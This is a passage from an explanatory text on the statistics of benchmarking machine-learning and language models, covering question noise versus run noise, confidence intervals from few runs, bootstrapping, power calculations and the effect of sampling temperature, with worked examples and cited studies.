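The weights add up to 1, and a lower place never gets more weight than a higher one. To choose them, the procedure leaves out one dataset at a time, estimates the chances from the others, and checks how much probability the estimate gave to the actual winner. It then selects the weights that do best on average.

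The TabZilla study compared 19 algorithms on 36 difficult datasets. CatBoost and XGBoost had the same number of wins, but XGBoost came second 16 times and CatBoost only 5 times, so Painsky's estimate ranks XGBoost first, with a 28% chance against CatBoost's 24%.

Painsky tested the estimates on held-out datasets from three published studies. The measure is the average logarithmic loss, which is lower when the actual winner had a higher estimated probability:

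| Study | New estimate | Share of wins | Borda count | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabZilla | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.91 | 1.97 |
| 51 classifiers, 121 datasets | 3.32 | 3.34 | 3.46 | 3.51 |
| 20 models, 111 datasets | 2.42 | 2.45 | 2.59 | 2.72 |

The new estimate was best each time, but its gains over counting wins were small. If the logarithms are natural, a loss of 1.78 corresponds to a probability of about 17% for the actual winner, and 1.86 to about 16%. In the second study, the p-value for the difference was 0.07.

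The comparison with the Borda count is less informative. Borda points measure how many rivals a method beats rather than its chance of coming first, which puts them at a disadvantage in this test. The TabZilla data also contained only the top three places on each dataset. In the third study, the Borda count and average rank gave different top threes, which is impossible if both use the same complete table. Earlier experiments that Pavão summarises, including one of Pavão's own, were more favourable to average rank, which did well on stability and on generalising to new tasks.

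For the invented table, Painsky's procedure gives a weight of 8/9 to first places, 1/9 to second places and nothing to third places. A's estimated chance of coming first in a new cell is 59%, and B's is 37%. These figures assume that new cells resemble the old ones, with two maths or code cells for every safety cell. If the next benchmark is another safety test, B is more likely than A to come first.

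## Noise from the questions and noise from the runs

Every rule for combining cells takes the scores as given, but each score depends partly on chance. In the invented table, A scores 62% on maths with backbone X and B scores 61%. B might have scored higher than A with different maths questions, or in another run on the same ones. *Question noise* is the variation in a score that comes from using these questions rather than other equally suitable ones. *Run noise* is the variation in a score between runs on the same questions. More runs reduce only run noise. How much that helps depends on whether the team wants to know one method's score or the difference between two.

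### What each kind of repetition measures

The table lists four things a team can repeat and the variation that each captures:

| What the team repeats | What the spread of scores includes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from one trained model | Random choices in answer generation | Training, prompt wording, choice of questions |
| Training and answers | The same, plus starting weights and the order of the training data | Prompt wording, choice of questions |
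| Answers under several prompts | Random choices in answer generation, plus sensitivity to wording | Training, choice of questions |
| Answers to a fresh set of questions | Random choices in answer generation, plus question noise | Training, prompt wording |

Rerunning the same trained model can change its score by several points. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-Bench-Verified. Across twelve combinations of model, agent software and sampling temperature, the best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Runs differed even when the model was set to always choose its most probable token. In one task with this setting, two runs of the same agent produced the same first 93 tokens and then phrased a sentence differently. One then searched a single file and failed,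 while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues cite earlier work that traces such differences to rounding errors, parallel computation and the way servers group requests.

Rerunning a trained model doesn't show what would happen if the team trained it again. A poor training recipe may have produced one good model by luck, and a hundred reruns would only measure how good that model is. A team that wants to recommend the recipe has to repeat the training.

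The classic measurements of training variation come from *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021). On five tasks, with models that are small by present standards, they changed each source of randomness 200 times while holding the others fixed. Resampling the data caused the most variation, about as much as the limited number of test examples would produce. Changing the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. Changing the order of the training data and repeating the search for good training settings each caused about as much as changing the starting weights.

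Many teams search for these settings once and then train several times with different starting weights. Bouthillier and colleagues showed that these runs are correlated because they share settings, so averaging more of them soon stops helping. Even on the task where this approach worked best, no number of runs gave a more precise average than two fully independent repetitions would. Varying everything except the search came much closer to the ideal on most tasks, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Their framework does not cover models that a team receives ready-made, such as those behind a commercial interface.

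There is less evidence on training seeds for large language models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. On the question-answering benchmark NQ, more pairs differed significantly than the random choice of questions alone would explain, but on HellaSwag, fewer did. The effect of the training seed therefore seems to depend on the benchmark.

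Prompts and scoring also add variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much each source contributes to the variance of an average score. On MMLU, the questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for 2.7%, with accuracy between 83.9% and 85.3% over four wordings. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off as a result. Counting those as wrong would have raised the prompt's share to 70%. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, Messing had language models judge whether answers were safe, and 73% of the variance came from differences between the judges. Reruns contributed less than 0.5%.

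### The variance of a mean score

A model's *success rate* on a question, *p*, is the share of runs in which it would answer correctly. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of a single answer is *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero for a question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, and it peaks at 0.25 when the success rate is 50%. Its average over all questions is the *within-question variance*, the source of run noise. Averaging *R* runs divides this variance by *R*.

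Success rates also differ from question to question, because some questions are harder. The variance of the success rates is the *between-question variance*, and more runs don't change it. A question picked at random therefore contributes the between-question variance plus the within-question variance divided by *R*. Averaging over *N* independently chosen questions divides the total by *N*:

variance of the mean score = (between-question variance + within-question variance / *R*) / *N*.

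The standard error is the square root of this variance. Miller derives the same formula and concludes that adding questions is the simplest way to reduce the variance, because it shrinks both parts.

Suppose two models each score 50% on 100 questions. The first always solves the same half of the questions and never solves the rest, so its between-question variance is 0.25 and its within-question variance is zero. The second has a 50% chance of solving each question, so its between-question variance is zero and its within-question variance is 0.25. After one run, both scores have a standard error of 5 points. After 25 runs, the standard error is still 5 points for the first model but has fallen to 1 point for the second.

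Each of the two models gets about half of the questions right in a single run, so the team can tell them apart only by running the questions again. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the NIST publication on statistical models, includes an example from real data. A group of language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The models were more consistent on each question in word problems about simple tables than in problems about whether an argument is logically valid, but their performance varied more between questions.

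The formula assumes that the questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller found that accounting for these groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a benchmark of this type.

It also requires the runs to vary independently from question to question. Random choices in answer generation normally vary this way, but a training seed may make a model better or worse on many questions at once, as Wang points out. A change of prompt or judge can do the same. This shared variation adds a variance term that shrinks only with more training runs, prompts or judges.

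If a team ignores that term, its intervals can become less trustworthy as the benchmark grows. Messing simulated this with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using one judge and one prompt. At 100 comparisons, nominal 95% intervals covered the average over all judges and prompts reasonably often. At 2,000 comparisons, they covered it 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that one judge and prompt.

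When runs vary independently, individual results allow a much more precise estimate of run noise than the printed scores, because one can count how often the runs disagree on each question instead of relying on the spread of a few run averages. In an example by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the averages has about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the disagreements.

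### These questions, or all questions of this kind

If the team only wants to know how well a model does on exactly these questions, the between-question variance drops out. No other questions are at stake, so the only uncertainty is run noise:

variance for these exact questions = within-question variance / (*N* × *R*).

This is NIST's benchmark accuracy, and the full formula applies to generalized accuracy. Wang considers the narrower target appropriate for a driving theory test with published questions, or for a list of important open problems. Most benchmarks are meant to measure an ability, so the choice of questions matters.

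Some leaderboards nevertheless print intervals that include only run noise. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on 89 command-line tasks, bases its intervals on repeated attempts at the same tasks. These intervals separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs in a ranking of 17 models. When Messing also included variation from the choice of tasks and of the software that connects a model to its tools, the intervals separated none of the pairs. Messing advises readers to treat intervals from reruns alone as lower bounds on uncertainty.

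Treating all runs as independent answers gives the wrong interval for either target. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, with five runs per problem at a temperature of 0.3. Pooling the runs gives 495 results per model, but five attempts at one problem provide much less information than attempts at five different problems.

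For GPT-4.1, the pooled 95% interval was 8.6 points wide. The correct width was 18.2 points for new problems of the same kind and 4.1 points for these 99 problems. For the median model, the pooled interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for these 99.

The size of the first error follows from the share of the total variance that lies between questions:

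factor by which the pooled interval is too narrow = √(1 + (*R* − 1) × share between questions).

In the LeetCode data, the median share was 0.744. With five runs, this gives a factor of 1.99, close to the 2.05 that Zhou and colleagues measured.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

The same LeetCode data suggest that repeated runs are hardly worth paying for. An infinite number of runs would remove all the run noise but leave the question noise, so the variance could fall at most by a factor of

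1 + within-question variance / between-question variance.

The median of this factor was 1.34. Because the width of an interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, unlimited reruns would make the median model's interval only 14% narrower than with a single run. The reduction ranged from 2% for Qwen-Turbo to 23% for Gemini 3 Flash. On average, a model had the same result in all five runs on 80% of the problems, which left little variation to average out.

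Wang reaches a more favourable conclusion about repeated runs, after measuring question noise and run noise in the differences between more than 100,000 pairs of models. Run noise was larger in most pairs. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, the standard error from question noise was typically less than half that from run noise. For two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point, it was only about a sixth. In that case, averaging 36 runs would let a team detect differences about a quarter as large as those it could detect with one run.

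The two results concern different quantities. The 14% is about the score of one model, while Wang's result is about the difference between two models on the same questions. In such a *paired comparison*, a hard question lowers both scores, so much of the question noise cancels out. The run noise does not cancel, because each model's random choices are its own. With *R* runs of each model,

variance of the difference = (question part + sum of the two within-question variances / *R*) / *N*,

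where the question part is the variance of the difference between the models' success rates. If both models have the same between-question variance, this is

question part = 2 × between-question variance × (1 − correlation).

The correlation measures how much the same questions are hard for the models. At a correlation of 1, question noise disappears from the comparison, although it still affects each model's own score.

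Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and two models each have a between-question variance of 0.15 and a within-question variance of 0.04. Their success rates correlate at 0.95 across questions. With one run, the variance of a model's score is (0.15 + 0.04) / 100 = 0.0019, so the standard error is 4.4 points. Averaging ten runs reduces it to 3.9 points.

For the difference, the question part is 2 × 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.015, a tenth of what it was for one score. The run part is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which is twice as large. One run of each model gives a standard error of √(0.095 / 100), or 3.1 points. Ten runs of each reduce the run part to 0.008 and the standard error to 1.5 points. The extra runs therefore halve the interval for the difference, while they narrow the interval for one score by only about a tenth.

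The benefit depends heavily on the correlation:

| Quantity | One run | Ten runs | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of one model | 4.4 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Difference, correlation 0 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Difference, correlation 0.5 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| Difference, correlation 0.8 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Difference, correlation 0.95 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

(All figures are standard errors in percentage points.)

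The row for a correlation of zero also applies when the two models answer different random samples of questions, or when a reader has only the two published scores and their standard errors. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, two models near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired comparison with one run. Either pairing or averaging lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

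Question noise also affects the comparison of A and B in the invented results table. With three runs per score, the difference between their scores on one benchmark has a standard error of 1.6 points from run noise alone. If the maths benchmark had 100 questions and the question part of the variance were 0.015, the standard error would be 2.0 points, twice A's lead. With unlimited runs, it would still be 1.2 points.

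### What remains of the disagreement

In the LeetCode study, Zhou and colleagues could not separate 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in the ranking at the 95% level. They had compared the models on the same problems, using all five runs, so a lack of pairing does not explain this result. Those 12 pairs were 0.6 to 5.5 points apart, and the other three were 6.9 to 8.3 points apart.

The probabilities published for the three separable pairs imply standard errors of about 3.3 to 3.6 points. Together with the published variances, these standard errors suggest that the models' success rates across questions correlated at roughly 0.6 to 0.8. In the table above, a correlation of 0.8 leaves a standard error of at least 2.4 points, so no number of reruns would resolve a difference of less than about 5 points. Most of the neighbours in the LeetCode ranking come from different model families. The correlation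 is likely to be higher between two versions of one model, such as those in Wang's training experiment.

The studies also differ in sampling temperature. Wang's finding holds mainly between 0.7 and 1, and the LeetCode study used 0.3. On the code-reasoning benchmark CRUXEval, run noise was larger than question noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2.

The type of task may also matter. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of the 500 tasks with one of the two agent programs, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across runs. The formula gives a within-question variance of about 0.11, which is half of the total, compared with a median share of about a quarter in the LeetCode study. An agent takes many steps, and an early difference between runs can change the steps that follow.

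Wang found that success rates on many benchmarks roughly follow a distribution in which half of the variance is between questions. Even under this distribution, unlimited reruns would narrow the interval for a single score by only 29%. Wang also assumes that two models of similar accuracy have the same success rate on every question, so all the noise in their difference comes from the runs. Real pairs fit this assumption to different degrees, so a team should measure both kinds of noise for the models it wants to compare.

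Averaging many runs can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. In an example by Wang, one model has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly, and another has a 61% chance. Enough runs would show that the second is better. But if each model answered every question many times and gave its most frequent answer, both would score 100%.

### More questions or more runs

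If a new question uses no more of the budget than another answer to an old one, a team that wants one precise score should run each question once and spend the rest of its budget on new questions. In Messing's comparison on MMLU, asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the same number of model calls to add questions first and vary the prompt once these ran out.

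Writing and checking a good question usually costs much more than generating an answer. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the best number of runs per question in that case:

best number of runs = √(within-question variance × cost of a question / (between-question variance × cost of an answer)).

With the invented models' variances and questions that cost 100 times as much as an answer, the best number of runs per question is about 5. For the difference between two models with a correlation of 0.95, it is about 16 runs of each model, even though every additional run requires two answers. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) also divides a fixed budget between tasks and repeats. It uses disagreements between runs on the same task to bound the possible error, so its intervals narrow when the repeats agree.

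Often the benchmark is fixed and the only choice is how many runs to pay for. Miller considers 198 questions and two models with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Going from one to ten answers per question reduces the smallest difference that a study would detect with 80% power from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (Miller uses 1/9 for the question part, but these assumptions give 1/12, which changes the figures to 12.9 and 6.8.)

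A team needs at least two runs on the same questions to find out whether more are worthwhile, because one run cannot separate the two kinds of noise. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three. In their data, this was enough for a rough estimate of how much further runs could help, but the uncertainty was large. With two runs, the 95% interval for the factor by which reruns could reduce the variance was typically 0.54 wide, while the median factor was only 1.34.

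## Confidence intervals from three to ten runs

Papers rarely report the answers to individual questions. They usually report the mean of a few runs, perhaps with a "±" after it. An interval calculated from those runs alone reflects only the variation between runs. Three runs give a poor estimate of even that variation, because the team has to estimate both it and the mean from the same three numbers.

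### Four kinds of error bar

Suppose again that method A's three runs on maths with backbone X scored 60, 62 and 64. A paper might print any of these bars around the mean of 62:

| Error bar | Here | What it describes | Effect of more runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest to highest run | 60 to 64 | The extremes so far | Gets wider |
| Mean ± standard deviation | 60 to 64 | How much single runs vary | Settles at a fixed width |
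| Mean ± standard error | 60.8 to 63.2 | How precisely the runs fix the mean | Gets narrower |
| 95% confidence interval | 57.0 to 67.0 | Where the true mean plausibly lies | Gets narrower |

The range and the standard deviation give the same bar here only by coincidence, because the range tends to grow with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the lowest and highest scores are on average 3.4 points apart with three runs, 6.2 with ten and 8.2 with 30. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) repeated a well-known comparison of algorithms that learn by trial and error. The original paper had shaded the area between the best and worst of five runs. The repeat used 30 runs and got a wider band, perhaps only because it had more runs.

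An error bar of one standard error is the shortest of the four. With three runs, it contains the true mean in only 58% of repetitions.

### The t interval

If the team knew the true standard deviation σ, the 95% interval for *n* runs would be the mean ± 1.96σ/√*n*, because a normally distributed quantity lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre 95% of the time. But the team has only an estimate, *s*, from the same runs. The distance between the sample mean and the true mean, measured in estimated standard errors, is

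*t* = (sample mean − true mean) / (*s* / √*n*).

When the runs happen to lie close together, *s* is too small and *t* becomes large. Large values are therefore more common than under a normal distribution. If the scores themselves are normal, *t* follows Student's t distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. Taking the value *t*\* that *t* stays within 95% of the time, and solving for the true mean, gives the interval

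sample mean ± *t*\* × *s* / √*n*.

For three runs *t*\* is 4.303, so an estimated standard deviation of 2 points gives a half-width of 4.303 × 2 / √3 = 5.0 points. Many papers use 1.96 regardless of the number of runs, which gives 2.3 points:

| Runs | *t*\* | Half-width with *t*\* | Half-width with 1.96 | True coverage with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.303 | 5.0 | 2.3 | 81% |
| 5 | 2.776 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 88% |
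| 10 | 2.262 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 92% |

Going from three runs to ten makes the t interval 3.5 times narrower. Averaging more runs accounts for a factor of 1.8, and the smaller t multiplier for a factor of 1.9.

The large multiplier is necessary because three runs give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation. If the true value is 2 points, the estimate will fall below 1 point in 22% of studies. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran ten closely related models three times each on MATH500. Accuracies were all between 84.1% and 87.9%, but the estimated standard deviations ranged from 0.1 to 1.9 points. Much of the variation in those estimates is probably due to chance.

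A team with a whole table of results can get shorter intervals by pooling the noise estimates from all its cells. The invented table has 24 combinations of method and cell, each contributing two degrees of freedom, for a total of 48. The multiplier is then 2.01, and the half-width for three runs falls from 5.0 to 2.3 points. This interval is about as short as the one with 1.96, but it has the right coverage if the noise is equal everywhere. The noise is often unequal, because scores vary more on benchmarks with fewer questions and less when they are close to 0 or 100%.

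### Rare failures

The t interval also assumes that scores are roughly normal, which nobody can check with three runs. Even ten runs can miss rare failures. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN, an algorithm that learns to act by trial and error, on a simple navigation task called PuddleWorld, and about 5% of training runs performed very badly. The chance of seeing no such failure in ten runs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

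In the example, none of the ten runs failed, so the sample mean was too high and the standard deviation too low. Four kinds of interval missed the true mean. An interval based on Bernstein's inequality, which makes very few assumptions, contained it, but such intervals are so wide that detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm took up to 1,000 runs. About 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals, and 30 for a good estimate of the mean.

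An interquartile mean would need fewer runs because it leaves out the worst quarter of them. Patterson and colleagues object that leaving them out would also hide the failures, which are part of how DQN behaves.

### Bootstrapping three runs

The *bootstrap* does not assume normality. A program draws *n* runs at random from the *n* observed ones, putting each back before drawing the next, and takes their mean. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the means form the *percentile interval*.

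With three runs there are only 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely draws. One of them consists of the lowest run three times, and its probability is 1/27, or 3.7%. A 95% interval cuts off only the lowest 2.5% of the means, so its lower end is the lowest score. Its upper end is the highest score for the same reason, so even after thousands of random draws the interval is just the range of the three scores.

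The range of the three runs misses the true median only if all three fall on the same side of it. This happens with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 25%, so the range covers the median 75% of the time. For normally distributed scores, the median equals the mean, so the range also covers the mean 75% of the time, and the bootstrap does worse than the interval that uses 1.96.

Five runs are still too few. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five training runs of the same algorithm on a simulated running task. The confidence intervals hardly overlapped, a t-test gave a p-value of 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference excluded zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had already reported a p-value of 0.0016 for the difference between two groups of five runs of one algorithm.

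To measure how often false positives occur, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups from them and tested for a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found a "significant" difference about 10% of the time. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different standard deviations, found one slightly more than 5% of the time.

Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. Patterson and colleagues instead recommend the bootstrap by default, and the t interval only after checking the distribution. For three to ten runs on one benchmark, Colas and colleagues' advice is safer, because bootstrap intervals are too narrow with so few runs, even when the scores are perfectly normal. Neither method can account for a type of failure that has not yet occurred in the runs.

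### When two intervals overlap

Many readers compare methods by checking whether their error bars overlap. This test is too strict when the bars show 95% intervals and too lenient when they show standard errors.

In the invented table, B scores 61 on maths with backbone X and C scores 55. If each method has three runs with an estimated standard deviation of 2 points, the t intervals are 56.0 to 66.0 and 50.0 to 60.0, which overlap by four points. But the two means are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions, so the uncertainty of the difference is smaller than the sum of the two uncertainties. The standard error of the difference is √(1.15² + 1.15²) = 1.63 points. With four degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.776, so the interval for the difference is 6 ± 4.5 points, or 1.5 to 10.5. This interval excludes zero, so B is significantly better than C in this cell even though their separate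 intervals overlap.

One-standard-error bars, by contrast, stop overlapping once the gap exceeds 2.3 points, about half the 4.5 points needed for significance.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating an interval for the difference between two methods whenever the methods' own intervals overlap. That interval can also be inconclusive if there are too few runs. In their comparison of the algorithms SPR and DER, SPR was not significantly better with 5 to 15 runs, but it was with more.

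### How many runs a comparison needs

A *power calculation* gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference of a chosen size. With *n* runs per method and a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two means has a standard error of σ√(2/*n*). To be significant at the 0.05 level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen in 80% of studies, the true difference Δ must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because a normal variable falls no more than 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. Setting Δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

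runs per method = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ².

To detect a difference of 1 point with a standard deviation of 2 points, a team needs 2 × 7.85 × 4 = 63 runs of each method. In the invented study, A leads B by 1 point in maths and code, with three runs of each method. If the true difference were 1 point, a study of that size would detect it about 8% of the time. When it did, it would exaggerate the difference, because with an estimated standard deviation of 2 points, an observed difference must exceed 4.5 points to be significant.

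With 80% power, three runs per method can detect a difference of about 6 points, five runs about 4 points and ten runs about 2.6 points. (These figures use the t distribution, because the formula is slightly too optimistic for so few runs.)

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models with reinforcement learning, does the same calculation for a measured standard deviation of about 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. According to the guide, many published gains are about 2 points, and almost nobody does a hundred runs.

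The number of runs needed depends on the claim as well as the noise. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) found that five or fewer training runs were enough to show that a repaired model beats the original, but that separating two very noisy settings whose success rates differed by 0.18 would have taken about 46. Most of the variation came from the choice of training data and unexplained differences between runs, and at most 10% came from the training seed. Changing only the seed would therefore have made the results look much more stable than they were.

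The calculation also needs the standard deviation, which teams usually estimate from a small pilot. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a one-sided test needs 17 runs per method. A pilot of five runs could easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%, and the team would then plan only seven. Colas and colleagues recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs, which is more than the 17 the formula prescribes and more than most studies do in total.

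### Pooling runs across tasks

A team that cares about the average over all cells needs fewer runs in each, because the noise in different cells partly cancels out. If A's true average lead over B across six cells were 1 point, 11 runs per cell would be enough to detect it.

Agarwal and colleagues used this in 2021 to get as much information as possible from small studies in deep reinforcement learning, where three to ten runs were normal because training was expensive. Their case study was Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games on which most papers had reported three or five runs. The researchers trained five published algorithms 100 times on every game, then simulated small studies by drawing a few of these runs at random.

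The usual summary, the median of the 26 game scores, varied so much that a useful confidence interval required 50 to 100 runs. The algorithm OTR scored higher than DER in the published results, but the larger sample suggested that DER might be better. The median was also biased when there were few runs, and a confidence interval does not correct that bias. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed by 0.03 from the expected median with 100 runs, on a scale where human-level play scores 1. This difference is more than a third of SPR's average lead over DrQ.

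Agarwal and colleagues recommend a *stratified bootstrap*, which resamples the runs separately within each game, calculates the summary over all games, and repeats this many times. To test the intervals, they drew 10,000 small sets from 200 runs of DER and counted how often the interval contained the value for all 200. For summaries over the 26 games, coverage came close to 95% with five to ten runs per game. For the mean score of a single game, reaching that coverage took at least 20 to 30 runs, and in many games coverage was still too low with 30.

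Pooling helps because errors in different games partly cancel, and because 26 games with three runs each can be resampled in an enormous number of ways. But it does not fully correct for having few runs per game. The bootstrap treats the three observed runs as the whole distribution, so it in effect divides the sum of their squared distances from the mean by three instead of two. For a mean over many tasks, this makes the interval √(2/3), or 82%, as wide as it should be, and its coverage is about 89%. Coverage is 92% with five runs and 94% with ten. Agarwal and colleagues also found that the intervals were too narrow with three runs.

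In the invented table, the t interval for A's mean score over the six cells is 60.0 ± 1.0 points, if the standard deviation is the same in every cell. The interval for a single cell is ± 5.0 points. B leads A in mean score by 6.0 ± 1.4 points, so new runs would almost certainly leave B ahead. C leads A by only 0.7 ± 1.4 points, so new runs could easily reverse the order. Like the stratified bootstrap, these intervals treat the tasks as fixed, so they do not cover the uncertainty about a seventh cell.

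### Small sets of questions

An interval can also be too narrow because the benchmark has few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, study the usual interval for an accuracy *p* measured on *N* questions, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which the mean of many independent results is approximately normal.

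With few results, the formula can give absurd intervals. A model that answers 18 of 20 questions correctly gets an interval from 77% to 103%. A model that answers all 20 correctly gets an interval of zero width, as if its true accuracy were certainly 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small benchmarks with known true accuracies and 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap also fell short. They recommend two alternatives:

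- The **Wilson interval** contains every possible true accuracy whose own standard error puts the observed score within 1.96 standard errors of it. For 20 correct answers out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%.
- A **Bayesian interval** starts from the assumption that all accuracies are equally likely and updates this with the results. For 20 out of 20, the middle 95% of the updated distribution runs from 83.9% to 99.9%.

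For two models that answered the same questions, they prefer a Bayesian model that estimates how strongly the two sets of answers are correlated. It gives a narrower interval than treating the two sets of answers separately, and it gives the probability that one of the two models is better than the other.

The main simulations favour the Bayesian intervals somewhat, because they draw the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the intervals assume. Bowyer and colleagues repeated the simulations with other distributions and found that Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the usual formula. They decline to say how many questions make the usual formula safe, because the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse for large benchmarks.

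These methods assume one answer per question, so a team with three runs on 20 questions can't enter them as 60 questions.

### The ten-run minimum

Hochlehnert and colleagues studied short tests whose scores are noisy from run to run. They evaluated nine trained language models with 7 billion parameters or fewer on three sets of maths problems, 20 times each, changing only the random seed for generating answers. Two of the sets, AIME'24 and AMC'23, have only 30 and 40 questions, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 or 2.5 points.

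The paper's text reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs. The upper figure is too high, because the standard deviation on 30 questions can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, if the answers to different questions vary independently. In the paper's main results table, which uses ten runs for the small tests, no standard deviation is above 9 points and most are between 3 and 6. The 15 points may be the difference between the best and worst of the 20 runs, which would fit a standard deviation of about 4.

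To find out how many runs are enough, Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged one to ten runs on AIME'24 and plotted how much the averages varied. The variation was extreme for one run, still large for two and much smaller for ten. They therefore propose at least ten runs for small benchmarks and use three for larger ones.

Ten runs were enough to reject some large claims. The OpenRS models were reported to gain 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning, but in the new evaluation, Open-RS1 scored 28.9% on AIME'24 and the model it was trained from scored 28.7%.

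Smaller gains are harder to judge. STILL-3, trained from the same base model, scored 34.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points against the base model's 4.8. Welch's method gives an interval of 1.1 to 10.9 points for the difference, so STILL-3 is probably better on these 30 questions, although Hochlehnert and colleagues count it among the models without a significant improvement. This is weak evidence of a general improvement, since AIME'24 is one of six benchmarks and the lead on AIME'25 was only 1.7 points. One of the paper's figures can also make gains look less certain than they are, because it compares the gains of newer models with the spread of the base model's single runs, and the mean of ten runs varies only about a third as much as a single run.

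Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, found similar noise in a different set of models, including some from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Two five-run averages could differ by 5 to 10 points on AIME, so the team used 50 to 64 runs on AIME 2025, several times the proposed minimum.

There is no natural threshold at ten. The standard error falls smoothly in proportion to 1/√*n*, so where the curve seems to flatten is a matter of judgment. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) applied much the same reasoning to a language model's ratings of lecture boards and settled on 50 runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* recommended no specific number and pointed to power calculations instead. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a set of guidelines for evaluating language models in software engineering, likewise proposes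 replacing rules such as "always run the benchmark 100 times" with a number based on the precision needed and the cost.

The number of runs needed varies widely with the standard deviation. For a 95% interval of ± 1 point, a team needs 4 runs if the standard deviation is 0.5 points, 18 if it is 2 points and 99 if it is 5 points. A minimum of ten runs would waste money in the first case and give false reassurance in the last, but it is still better than the single run that many papers used. Beyond the first few runs, the exact number can matter little. On the programming problems of Zhou and colleagues, choosing five runs when the best number was 16 would widen the interval by only 1.3%.

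With only 30 questions, question noise soon outweighs run noise. When the base model's AIME'24 results are used to measure its ability on similar questions, the estimated standard error is 8.3 points after one run, 6.9 after ten and 6.7 after an unlimited number.

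## How sampling temperature affects the variation

Part of the run noise in a language model's score comes from random sampling. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software draws one token at random using those probabilities. *Sampling temperature* controls how predictable this draw is. Lowering the temperature makes the draw more predictable, but it can also change the scores, and in some experiments it did not make them any steadier.

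### The formula

The model first gives each token *i* a raw score *zᵢ*, its *logit*. The *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / (sum of exp(*zⱼ* / *T*) over all tokens *j*),

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose there are only three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The first token therefore has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit before the exponential, which favours the first token more strongly:

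| Temperature | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | almost 0% |

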